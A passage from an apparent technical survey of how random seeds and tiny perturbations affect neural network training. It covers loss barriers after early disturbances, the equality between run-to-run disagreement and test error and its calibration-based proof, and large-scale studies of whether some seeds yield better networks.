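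Jordan also measured disagreement after multiplying one randomly chosen starting weight by 1.001. After short training runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks trained with different seeds. After 128 epochs, the rates were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first training step, had a similar effect.

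A likely reason is that short training ends before a small difference has grown to its full size. If so, training length might also explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues found unequal effects. But their experiment also used a different network from Summers and Dinneen's, and no one has varied only the training length between the two set-ups.

For long training, these results weaken the case for the common practice of comparing two training procedures using the same seed, which is meant to make chance affect both equally. Even a slight change in procedure alters the weights by more than one bit, so the two networks may differ as much as if their seeds had been unrelated. Averaging each procedure's results over several seeds is safer.

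### When two runs separate

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when in training the separation happens. They trained one network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and continued training the copies with different data orders and augmentation. They checked whether the error rose along the straight line between the two networks' final weights. If the error did not rise, they called the original network stable at the step where the copies branched.

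Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, summarize this work as finding that training is unstable early on, and that copies branched after this period end in the same basin. However, the copies receive different random choices at every step after branching, so the design does not isolate the effect of a disturbance at one moment.

Kwok and colleagues disturbed one of two copies of a network once, then trained both with identical data and deterministic arithmetic. Without the disturbance, the final networks were exactly the same. The disturbance either imitated an extra training step on a separate batch or added random noise to the weights. They measured the size of each disturbance relative to the overall size of the network's starting weights.

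After training, they compared each pair of networks in four ways:

- the distance between their weights;
- the loss barrier on the straight line between them;
- the same barrier after reordering hidden units to align the networks;
- the difference between their internal representations of the same inputs, measured as an angle from 0 (identical) to π/2 (dissimilar).

Kwok and colleagues ran their main experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, training for 25,000 steps to about 89% accuracy. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight by an amount well below hardware rounding noise also produced one. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through training, only very large disturbances, of about 10%, still produced a barrier.

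Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers. Because the two networks started as copies, Kwok and colleagues consider it unlikely, though not impossible, that the networks learned the same function with their units in a different order. The networks' internal representations also diverged more when the disturbance was earlier or larger, which is independent evidence of a real difference.

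Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers each made the early phase less sensitive, but even combining them left barriers after a disturbance at the first step. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) are unclear, because the main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, while the appendix reports the opposite for both.

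The comparison with chaotic systems also has limits. In the standard linear approximation of such a system, a small difference grows exponentially. Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues have no explanation for the growth they observed.

Summers and Dinneen had found a much longer period in which randomness matters. They trained networks identically at first, then let one source of randomness vary. When they let it vary after 50 of the 500 epochs, the networks' final accuracies differed nearly as much as when it varied from the start. Waiting longer reduced the differences only gradually.

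The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in how long the randomness lasted and in what they measured. Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue for the remaining epochs, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers between networks, but even networks with no barrier between them differed in their internal representations.

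The early phase therefore strongly influences which basin a run reaches, but it does not fully determine the network's predictions. Jordan measured the predictions more directly. The two networks disagreed less when Jordan changed the single weight later in training, which fits a sensitivity that fades with time.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on a new task, so all runs can start from the same weights, which already contain learned features. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. When fine-tuning started from the fully pretrained networks, disturbances of up to 1% produced barriers of at most 0.01 in both cases. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights had much larger barriers.

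The fine-tuned weights still moved apart. For the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.001% near the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4 between the two networks. A disturbance a thousand times larger increased the distance only to 40.4. Training magnified even the tiny disturbance, but both networks remained in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues do not report disagreement rates, and the absence of a barrier does not show how many predicted labels changed.

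More pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned published checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of the language model BERT, on five tasks. The checkpoints were from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks that test inferences between sentences, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. It was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, reaching 91% on QNLI compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

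Kwok and colleagues suggest that the longest-trained checkpoint may have become too specialized in its pretraining data. They point to its low accuracy before fine-tuning, 44% on QNLI and 47% on RTE. Both tasks have two possible answers, so these scores are close to chance and give the explanation little support.

OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Longer pretraining again reduced stability in some cases. In the language models, the distance between two networks' weights had little or no relation to the barrier between them, although the two were closely related in the smaller image classifiers. Conclusions from small classifiers may therefore not apply to large language models.

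### No single random choice selects the outcome

In an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, networks that differed only in one bit of their starting weights disagreed on 10.6% of images. Networks with different starting weights, data order, augmentation and rounding disagreed on 10.7%. If the starting weights determined which function a network learned, networks with nearly identical starting weights should have disagreed much less. The same reasoning applies to data order and augmentation, which were identical in the one-bit runs.

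When the arithmetic is deterministic, repeating a run exactly with the same seed gives the same network. But no part of the seed reliably determines which function the network learns, because a tiny change elsewhere in the run can lead to a different one. This conclusion applies to long training from random weights. Sharing those starting weights still narrows the range of outcomes, and in the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues it reduced disagreement from 7.96% to 5.74%. Starting all runs from the same pretrained network can narrow the range further by keeping them in one basin.

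Training can be sensitive to a small change even when the possible outcomes differ little. The same one-bit change led to 0.30% disagreement on MNIST and 20.6% on ImageNet. Training was sensitive in both cases, but on MNIST the possible outcomes were almost the same function, at least on the test images.

These rates also do not show whether the networks rely on different features of an image. Researchers can check this by testing the networks on images in which two features, such as shape and texture, point to different labels.

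## Disagreement between runs as an estimate of test error

In several of the experiments above, networks disagreed about as often as they erred. Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14 had a test error of about 10%, and runs with different seeds disagreed on 10.7% of images. Garipov and colleagues' ResNet-164 networks had a test error of about 21.5% on CIFAR-100 and disagreed on about 20% of images. Disagreement can lie anywhere between zero and twice the error, so there is no obvious reason for the two rates to be close. If they were reliably close, one could estimate a network's test error without test labels by training it twice and measuring how often the two copies disagree.

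### From a bound to a near-equality

Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, worked out what disagreement reveals about error when there are only two classes. They considered classifiers trained on separate random samples of the same size. Let *e*ₓ be the share of such classifiers that mislabel an input *x*. With two classes, two classifiers disagree on *x* exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*ₓ(1 − *e*ₓ). Averaging over inputs gives the expected disagreement rate *d* in terms of the expected test error *e*:

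*d* = 2(*e* − mean of *e*ₓ²)

Disagreement therefore depends on how the mistakes are spread over the inputs. If all classifiers fail on the same inputs, every *e*ₓ is 0 or 1, the mean of the squares equals *e*, and disagreement is zero. If every input is equally likely to be mislabelled, every *e*ₓ equals *e* and the disagreement rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is the independent-errors value for two classes. The mean of the squares cannot be smaller than *e*², so expected disagreement cannot exceed this value. Solving for *e* gives a lower bound on the error:

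*e* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2*d*))/2

A disagreement rate of 10% thus means the error is at least 5.3%. The same inequality gives an upper bound of 94.7%, which is too loose to be useful.

Low disagreement does not guarantee low test error, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every input never disagrees with its copies, however often it is wrong. Madani and colleagues tried to catch such cases by using the larger of the lower bound and the training error as their estimate. This estimate can still be too low, because a classifier could memorize its training examples and give the same answer to every other input.

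They tested the estimate on text classification and several other two-class tasks, using support vector machines, an older method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They split each training set into halves, trained one classifier on each half, and measured disagreement on unlabeled data. When the training examples were a random sample, the estimate was too low, and cross-validation, which tests a classifier on held-out training examples, was more accurate. In active learning, the learning procedure chooses which examples people should label, and it tends to choose hard ones. Cross-validation therefore overestimated the error on ordinary inputs, and disagreement on ordinary unlabeled inputs was a much closer estimate.

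Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, conjectured a much stronger relation for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. If two such classifiers of the same type train on independent samples, the share of test inputs on which they agree should roughly match their test accuracy. A disagreement rate of 10% would then mean an error of about 10%, whereas the earlier bound guarantees only 5.3%. Jiang and colleagues, summarizing the paper's experiments, report that the match held for neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines across training sets of various sizes.

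Nakkiran and Bansal also proved the equality, under specific assumptions about the data, for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the most similar training example. An example shows informally why the rates should match. Suppose 70% of photographs of a certain kind are labelled "wolf" and 30% "husky". With enough training data, the nearest example to a new photograph of this kind is practically a random one of the same kind, so its label is "wolf" with probability 0.7. The new photograph's true label is another random draw from the same 70:30 mixture, and so is the answer of a classifier trained on a separate sample. The two classifiers therefore differ from each other as often as either differs from the true label, which is 42% of the time.

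This reasoning depends on separate samples. Two nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same training data would find the same nearest example and always agree.

### Same data, different seeds

Jiang and colleagues found that the expected disagreement rate between two runs of a neural network nearly equals their expected test error, even when the runs share all their training data. They named exact equality between the two quantities the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE).

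Their main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tried two options each for the network's width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and use of data augmentation, and stopped training when a network classified every training example correctly. For each configuration, they trained pairs of networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of their data, the data, or both the data and starting weights. When the data differed, the two networks trained on disjoint halves of the training set.

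Pairs with separate data disagreed about 1.0 to 1.1 times as often as they erred. For pairs with the same data, the ratio of disagreement to error was typically between 0.77 and 1. To measure the rates more precisely, Jiang and colleagues then trained 100 networks per setting with one configuration, using only 10,000 training examples, which explains the high error rates:

| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: disagreement | Ratio | CIFAR-100: error | CIFAR-100: disagreement | Ratio |
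|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.04 | 67.9% | 69.5% | 1.02 |
| Data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.04 | 68.2% | 69.8% | 1.02 |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.91 | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.87 |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.90 | 67.9% | 58.8% | 0.87 |

Networks that shared all their training examples disagreed on 30.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and networks that shared none disagreed on 34.8%, so sharing the data removed only about an eighth of the disagreement. Changing the starting weights had nearly the same effect as changing the data order, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that long training magnifies any small difference to about the same size.

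Disagreement also tracked changes in test error across configurations. On CIFAR-10, R², the share of the variation in test error explained by a linear fit to disagreement, was 0.98 for pairs with different starting weights and 0.94 for pairs with different data orders. These values are high partly because data augmentation separates the configurations into two groups. Within each group, R² fell to about 0.9 for starting weights and 0.73 for data order. Disagreement is thus better at detecting large differences in error than at ranking similar configurations.

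Estimates from a single pair of networks were off by 11% of the error rate on average, and averaging over four pairs reduced this to 3%. For a network with 20% test error, the average miss would be about two percentage points with one pair and less than one with four.

Runs that start from the same pretrained network share most of their features, which could make their disagreement differ from the test error. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The runs had the same starting weights except in the new final layer, and they also differed in data order and augmentation. When the training and test pictures were of the same kind, disagreement was 1.04 to 1.32 times the test error. The excess may be chance, because the error rates were only 2 to 5% and the gaps of up to 1.7 percentage points were about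 as large as the spread between runs. The match was less consistent when the training and test pictures were of different kinds.

Fully connected networks trained on the whole MNIST digit dataset were an exception and deviated more from the equality between disagreement and test error. They came close to it when trained on only 2,000 examples.

### Why easy and hard inputs do not explain it

A simple explanation would be that every input is either easy or hard. All runs label an easy input correctly, so error and disagreement are both zero. On a hard input, every run guesses at random among the *K* classes. A guess is wrong with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*, and two guesses differ with the same probability. Error and disagreement would then be equal on every input, and so on average.

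Nakkiran and Bansal found that the data contradict this explanation. If it were right, the share of runs that mislabel an input would always be either zero or (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes. The actual shares do not cluster at these two values. Disagreement is larger than error on many inputs and smaller on many others. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own networks.

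For example, if 80% of runs label a picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog", two runs disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, whatever the picture shows. The runs err 20% of the time if it shows a cat and 80% of the time if it shows a dog. Neither error rate equals the disagreement rate, so the two can match only when averaged over both kinds of picture. If ten pictures with this 80:20 vote consist of eight cats and two dogs, the average error is (8 × 20% + 2 × 80%)/10 = 32%, the same as the disagreement rate.

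### How calibration makes the two rates equal

In this example the votes are calibrated, since 80% of the runs vote for "cat" and 80% of the pictures are cats. Jiang and colleagues proved that if votes are calibrated in this way, the disagreement between runs equals the test error on average.

For two classes, take all inputs on which a share *q* of runs vote for class 0. Two independent runs disagree on such an input if one votes for class 0 and the other for class 1, which has probability

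*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Calibration means that a share *q* of these inputs truly belong to class 0. On those, a run errs with probability 1 − *q*. The remaining share 1 − *q* belong to class 1, and there a run errs with probability *q*. The error rate in the group is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Within each such group, the true labels have the same distribution as the labels from a randomly chosen run. Comparing one run with another therefore gives the same result as comparing it with the true labels, as in the nearest-neighbour example. So error and disagreement are equal in every group, and they stay equal when all the groups are combined.

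With more than two classes, the most direct condition is class-wise calibration, which applies to each class's share of the votes. Jiang and colleagues found that individual classes met this condition only roughly, and they proved that a weaker one is enough.

Class-aggregated calibration pools all pairs of an input and a class in which the class received a share *q* of the votes, and requires the class to be the true one in a share *q* of them. An input can appear more than once, so a picture with votes of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 contributes two pairs at *q* = 0.4. Errors for different classes can cancel. Suppose that when each gets 0.3 of the votes, "cat" is right 40% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. If both cases are equally common, their pooled rate is 30%, as required, although neither class is calibrated by itself.

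The proof counts the contribution of each pair. Suppose there are *N* pairs in which a class received a share *q* of the votes.

- Disagreement: two runs disagree when the first votes for some class and the second does not. Each pair contributes *q*(1 − *q*) to the expected number of disagreements, so together they contribute *Nq*(1 − *q*).
- Error: a run errs when it does not vote for the true class. Calibration makes the class true in *Nq* of the pairs, and in each of these a run misses it with probability 1 − *q*. Together they also contribute *Nq*(1 − *q*).

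Every input has exactly one true class, so summing over all values of *q* counts each possible error once, and the total error equals the total disagreement.

The usual expected calibration error covers only the top class, so Jiang and colleagues defined a class-aggregated calibration error. For each *q*, it takes all input-class pairs to which the ensemble assigns probability *q* and computes the absolute difference between *q* and the share of those pairs in which the class is correct. It then sums these differences, each weighted by the average number of such pairs per input. They proved that the gap between expected disagreement and expected test error never exceeds this sum.

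The bound holds in the experiments, but it is loose. On CIFAR-10, networks with different data and starting weights had a calibration error of 0.044 and a gap between disagreement and test error of 0.012. When only the starting weights differed, both were larger, at 0.098 and 0.030. For CIFAR-100 with different starting weights, the calibration error was 0.38, so with an observed disagreement of 59.5%, the bound would guarantee only that the test error is between 21% and 98%. The actual gap was 8.7 percentage points. The bound is loose partly because deviations in opposite directions add up in the calibration error but can cancel in the gap.

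Whether disagreement is above or below test error shows which kind of miscalibration dominates. If 90% of runs vote for one of two classes, but that class is right only 80% of the time, two runs disagree on an average of 18% of these inputs, while the average error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 26%. Overconfident votes push disagreement below error. Runs trained on the same data can learn the same misleading patterns and so agree too often, which may be why disagreement fell below error in the same-data rows of the table.

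The disagreement rate can equal the test error even when the votes are not calibrated. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes in which 10% of runs vote for class 0 on each input in one half of the data, and 20% do so on each input in the other half. The overall disagreement rate is 25%. If 25% of the inputs in the first half belong to class 0 and none in the second half do, the votes are miscalibrated in both halves. The error is 30% in the first half and 20% in the second, which also averages to 25%.

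The proof does not rely on anything specific to neural networks or training. A single classifier that draws its labels at random from calibrated probabilities would also disagree with itself as often as it errs. The theorem shows that disagreement matches error when the votes of separate runs are calibrated, but Jiang and colleagues leave open why those votes are calibrated. They also do not fully explain why one pair of networks gives a good estimate. The theorem concerns an average over all possible runs, and the votes of just two networks are badly calibrated.

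### A test on results published for another purpose

Bhojanapalli and colleagues studied how to reduce churn, not how to estimate error, but their baseline networks allow a further test. They trained each network ten times with different starting weights, data orders and augmentation. Besides the datasets already described, they used iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plant and animal species. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report the accuracy and churn, from which the ratio and the independent-errors value follow. They also report churn separately for the inputs that a network classified correctly and those it did not:

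| Dataset and network | Test error | Disagreement | Ratio | Independent-errors value | Churn on correct inputs | Churn on misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 | 11.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 1.00 | 46.3% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| SVHN, LeNet5 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.11 | 23.8% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 24.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 | 42.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
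| iNaturalist, ResNet-v2-50 | 39.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 | 62.8% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

On the three datasets of small images, disagreement is close to the test error. Jiang and colleagues found the two to be equal on these same datasets, though the networks here are different and two of them are much more accurate. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, disagreement is only about two thirds of the error. Assuming equality would have given an estimate of 15% for the ImageNet error, when it was 24%.

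The last two columns help to locate the difference. When one network gets an input wrong, another run can repeat the same wrong label, correct it, or give a different wrong label. Because the runs have nearly equal accuracy, the published figures are enough to work out how often each happens:

| Dataset | Same wrong label | Right label | Different wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
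| CIFAR-100 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| SVHN | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| iNaturalist | 46% | 15% | 40% |

For two equally accurate networks, the ratio of disagreement to test error is 1 plus the share of one network's mistakes that the other gets right, minus the share that the other repeats with the same wrong label. Disagreement therefore equals test error exactly when these two shares are equal. On CIFAR-100, both are 31%. On ImageNet, the second network repeats a mistake about three times as often as it gets the example right.

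Each input has three labels, one from each of the two runs and the true one. If disagreement equals test error, then among inputs where exactly two labels match, the true label is the odd one out as often as each run's label is. On ImageNet, the true label is the odd one out on 13% of images and each run's label on only about 4.5%, so the runs agree with each other more often than with the true label.

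The choice of network may have contributed to the low ratios on ImageNet and iNaturalist, because both used ResNet-v2-50 and none of the small datasets did. Difficulty alone cannot explain the low ratios, because the error on CIFAR-100 was slightly higher than on ImageNet and the ratio there was 1.00. The number of classes does not have a consistent effect either, since the ratio was higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. However, both have far fewer classes than ImageNet and iNaturalist.

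Another plausible but unproven explanation is that the ImageNet and iNaturalist networks may not have fitted their training data perfectly. Nakkiran and Bansal limited their conjecture to classifiers that do, and Jiang and colleagues trained their networks until they did. A classifier that memorizes individual examples reproduces the randomness of their labels in its predictions, whereas one that learns only the general pattern would answer "wolf" for every photograph of the 70:30 kind in the earlier example. Separate runs would then never disagree on such photographs, although each would be wrong on 30% of them. Testing this would take runs on ImageNet that differ only in how long they train and how fully they fit the data.

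The other conjecture is that the labels lead runs to make the same mistakes. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a screen and a mouse, but ImageNet gives it only one label. If every run picks the most prominent object and the label is for a different one, they all make the same mistake. On iNaturalist, runs might all choose the more common of two closely related species that look alike. This would explain why runs repeat so many wrong labels on ImageNet. It fits iNaturalist less well, because runs there repeated mistakes no more often than on CIFAR-10. iNaturalist is unusual because when one run was wrong, another was rarely right.

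The theorem implies that the votes on these datasets are not calibrated. The gap between error and disagreement is never larger than the class-aggregated calibration error, so the calibration error must be at least about 0.09 on ImageNet and 0.12 on iNaturalist. Jiang and colleagues suggest that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the test data resemble the training data, but these two datasets are evidence against relying on that.

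The equality also depends on how much randomness enters training. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-32, the ratio of disagreement to error was 0.95 when everything varied, 0.68 when the runs shared their starting weights, and 0.45 when only the hardware arithmetic varied. Removing randomness makes the votes more unanimous but not more accurate, so they become overconfident. Jiang and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.90 when only the data order differed, well above the 0.68 for shared starting weights, so the result depends on the network and the training procedure even when the dataset is the same and the source of randomness is similar.

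### Checking calibration requires labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the theory has little practical use. To know whether disagreement estimates error well on a new dataset, one must know whether the votes are calibrated on that dataset. Checking this requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. After reading a draft of the critique, Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

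One way around this circularity would be to measure calibration once, on labelled data, and assume that it stays the same elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 Wide-ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the calibration error for test images on which the networks' disagreement was below a threshold, then raised the threshold step by step. Calibration became worse as the threshold rose, both on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10.

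The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs for which an estimate of error would be most useful. But the estimate does not necessarily get worse as the guarantee weakens. In the same experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement rose, and test error increased almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal checked whether this was only because few images had high disagreement, and found that on CINIC-10 each step still added about 10,000 images. They conclude that these networks' behaviour has a real regularity that the calibration measures do not explain.

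They also shortened the proof considerably. If one draws a label at random from the votes, the chance that a second draw matches it is the accuracy that the votes predict. The expected disagreement rate is one minus this predicted accuracy, so it equals the expected test error exactly when the predicted accuracy is right on average over all inputs. Class-aggregated calibration requires the predicted accuracy to be right at every vote share, so the equality follows almost immediately. If all vote shares were pooled into a single bin, the calibration error would be the gap between error and disagreement.

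Calibration therefore explains the result less than it first appears to, because it is a stricter version of the same condition. It can still be tested separately at each vote share, which the equality alone does not allow. Jiang and colleagues found that with 100 networks the observed frequencies closely followed the vote shares across the whole range, which a match between average disagreement and average test error would not have guaranteed.

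When the runs' votes are calibrated, two runs disagree as often as a single run is wrong. Training does not guarantee calibrated votes, as results on ImageNet and iNaturalist show, so the equality is common in classifiers trained on small images but does not always hold.

Even where the pattern holds, better training data may not be able to remove all of the disagreement. Kirsch and Gal distinguish between uncertainty caused by ambiguous inputs and uncertainty about which model is right. The disagreement rate does not separate the two, since an even split gives a rate of 50% whatever its cause. If a blurred picture could equally well be a cat or a dog, calibrated runs will split evenly over it, and more examples will not change that. If runs split evenly because the training set had too few pictures of an unusual breed, adding such pictures could bring them into agreement.

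## Statistics over many thousands of runs: whether some seeds are better

Training runs differ in their overall accuracy as well as in their individual predictions. If some seeds reliably produced better networks, part of the disagreement between runs would come from differences in quality, and it would make sense to train many times and keep the best network.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that computer vision researchers would widely accept as a real improvement if it came from a new method. With longer training, accuracy across 500 seeds still ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%, and the spread did not narrow after accuracy stopped rising. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others,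 and suspected that many published results are overstated because researchers search for lucky seeds without realizing it.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends tuning the seed like the learning rate or any other setting. That only makes sense if a seed that does well on one test set also does well on new data. A stable spread of scores on one test set does not establish this, because a network can score well by happening to get a few more of that set's images right.

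### Lucky seeds on fresh images

Jordan tested this by training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed:

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) | Best run minus worst run (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and compared each network's accuracy on them. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, these networks were about 0.26 points above average on the first half, so more than 90% of their lead disappeared. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

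After short training, accuracy on the two halves was strongly correlated, so some of those networks really were better. Some of the differences among Picard's networks, which were less accurate than Jordan's fully trained ones, may also have been real, but the spread alone is not enough to establish that. For Jordan's 64-epoch networks, choosing a seed by its test score would have been almost useless.

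### Errors as independent coin flips

If a network's errors on different images were unrelated, a network with above-average accuracy on one half of the test set would have no expected advantage on the other half. Jordan illustrates this kind of independence with two test images. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% labelled the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of networks would be expected to get both right. The observed share was 21.83%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

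To test all the images together, Jordan treated each one as a biased coin. If a share *e*ᵢ of runs mislabel image *i*, its coin comes up "error" with probability *e*ᵢ. Flipping one coin per image simulates the test result of one run. When the flips are independent, the variance of the error rate on *n* images is

(1/*n*²) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)

For the 64-epoch networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the observed 0.149. After four epochs, the prediction was 0.22 but the observed value was 0.56, so errors on different images were far from independent.

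Jordan also checked whether errors on pairs of images were independent. Among the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points, and the images in those pairs looked alike. This count would be weak evidence by itself, because tiny dependencies add up over so many pairs. If the covariance of two errors (the chance that both occur minus the product of their separate chances) averaged just 0.0001, far below the two-point threshold, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, more than six times the observed value. The close match between the predicted and observed standard deviations rules out an average covariance that large.

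### Estimating true differences in quality

The same comparison gives an estimate of how much networks differ in true quality, meaning their error rate over all images of the kind from which the test set is a sample. Jordan subtracts the variance expected from independent coin flips from the observed variance:

σ² = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [variance of test error − (1/*n*²) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)]

The variance of a test score is the sum of the variances for single images and the covariances between different images. Subtracting the single-image variances leaves the covariances, which measure differences in true quality between networks. A better network makes fewer errors on images in general, so errors on otherwise unrelated images are correlated across networks. Jordan proves that this estimate is unbiased.

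The estimated standard deviation of true quality was 0.52 percentage points after four epochs and 0.033 after 64. After 64 epochs, even someone who knew the true quality of 100 networks could gain only about 0.08 points by picking the best. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan observed a standard deviation of 0.118 points on the standard test images and estimated 0.034 for true quality.

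The method needs many runs because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Differences in true quality account for about 5% of the observed variance among the 64-epoch networks. With 60,000 runs, the sampling error of the observed variance is about 0.6%, so an effect of this size is detectable. With 1,000 runs, the error is about 4.5%, nearly as large as the effect, so the ImageNet estimate is much less certain.

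### From disagreement to the spread in accuracy

With two classes, disagreement determines how much accuracy should vary between runs if errors are independent across images. As in Madani and colleagues' analysis, two runs disagree on image *i* with probability 2*e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ). Averaging this over the test set gives the disagreement rate *d*, so

Σᵢ *e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ) = *nd*/2

Inserting this into the coin-flip formula gives

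variance of test accuracy = *d*/(2*n*)

If the GDE holds, *d* equals the test error *e*, and the variance becomes *e*/(2*n*). Jordan derives this version from class-wise calibration. The derivation includes an extra term for differences in true quality, and this term is close to zero after long training.

For a test error of 5% and 10,000 test images, the variance is 0.05/20,000, and the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. The common binomial formula for the variance, *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. It would be right if errors were independent and every image had the same 5% chance of error, but in practice most runs agree on most images, and an image that every run gets right adds no variance. The binomial formula does describe how much one network's score would change with a new random test set.

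Jordan tested *e*/(2*n*) on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predictions fit the observed variation with an R² of 0.996, and their mean squared error was about 70 times smaller than the binomial formula's. But the tasks all use the same images, so their results are not independent confirmations.

With more than two classes, two runs can also disagree by giving different wrong labels, which does not affect accuracy, so *d*/(2*n*) is an upper limit on the variance if errors are independent. For the 64-epoch networks, whose error was 5.58%, the upper limit on the standard deviation is 0.167 points if the GDE holds, not far above the observed 0.149. Jordan also proves a lower limit on the variance for *k* classes, *e*/(*nk*), which gives a standard deviation of at least 0.075 points here.

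### Training that produces better and worse networks

Too high a learning rate also creates real differences between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of several learning rates. A rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. Doubling that rate raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the estimated variance in true quality fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that does not make true quality vary noticeably.

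Training setups with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much accuracy varies between runs. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered accuracy to about 87.5%, but removing augmentation led to over 3.5 times as much variance between runs.

The clearest exception is the language model BERT-Large. Jordan fine-tuned it and the smaller BERT-Base 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC has 3,668 training examples, 407 validation examples and 1,725 test examples.

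| Model | Standard deviation of test error (percentage points) | Estimated standard deviation of true quality (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The best 15% of BERT-Base seeds on the validation examples were only 0.09 points better than average on the test examples. With 1,000 runs, the 0.21 estimate for BERT-Base has a wide margin of error, and the true variation could be almost zero. Nearly all of BERT-Large's variation was real, and its accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Repeating the fine-tuning and keeping the network that does best on validation data, as Bethard advises, is therefore useful for BERT-Large. Jordan does not try to explain the instability.

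Even then, the benefit applies only to one trained network. Because a one-bit change early in training can send a run to a different outcome, there is no reason to expect a seed that worked well in one set-up to work well in another. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds and found that none, including the popular choice of 42, was consistently better.

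### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

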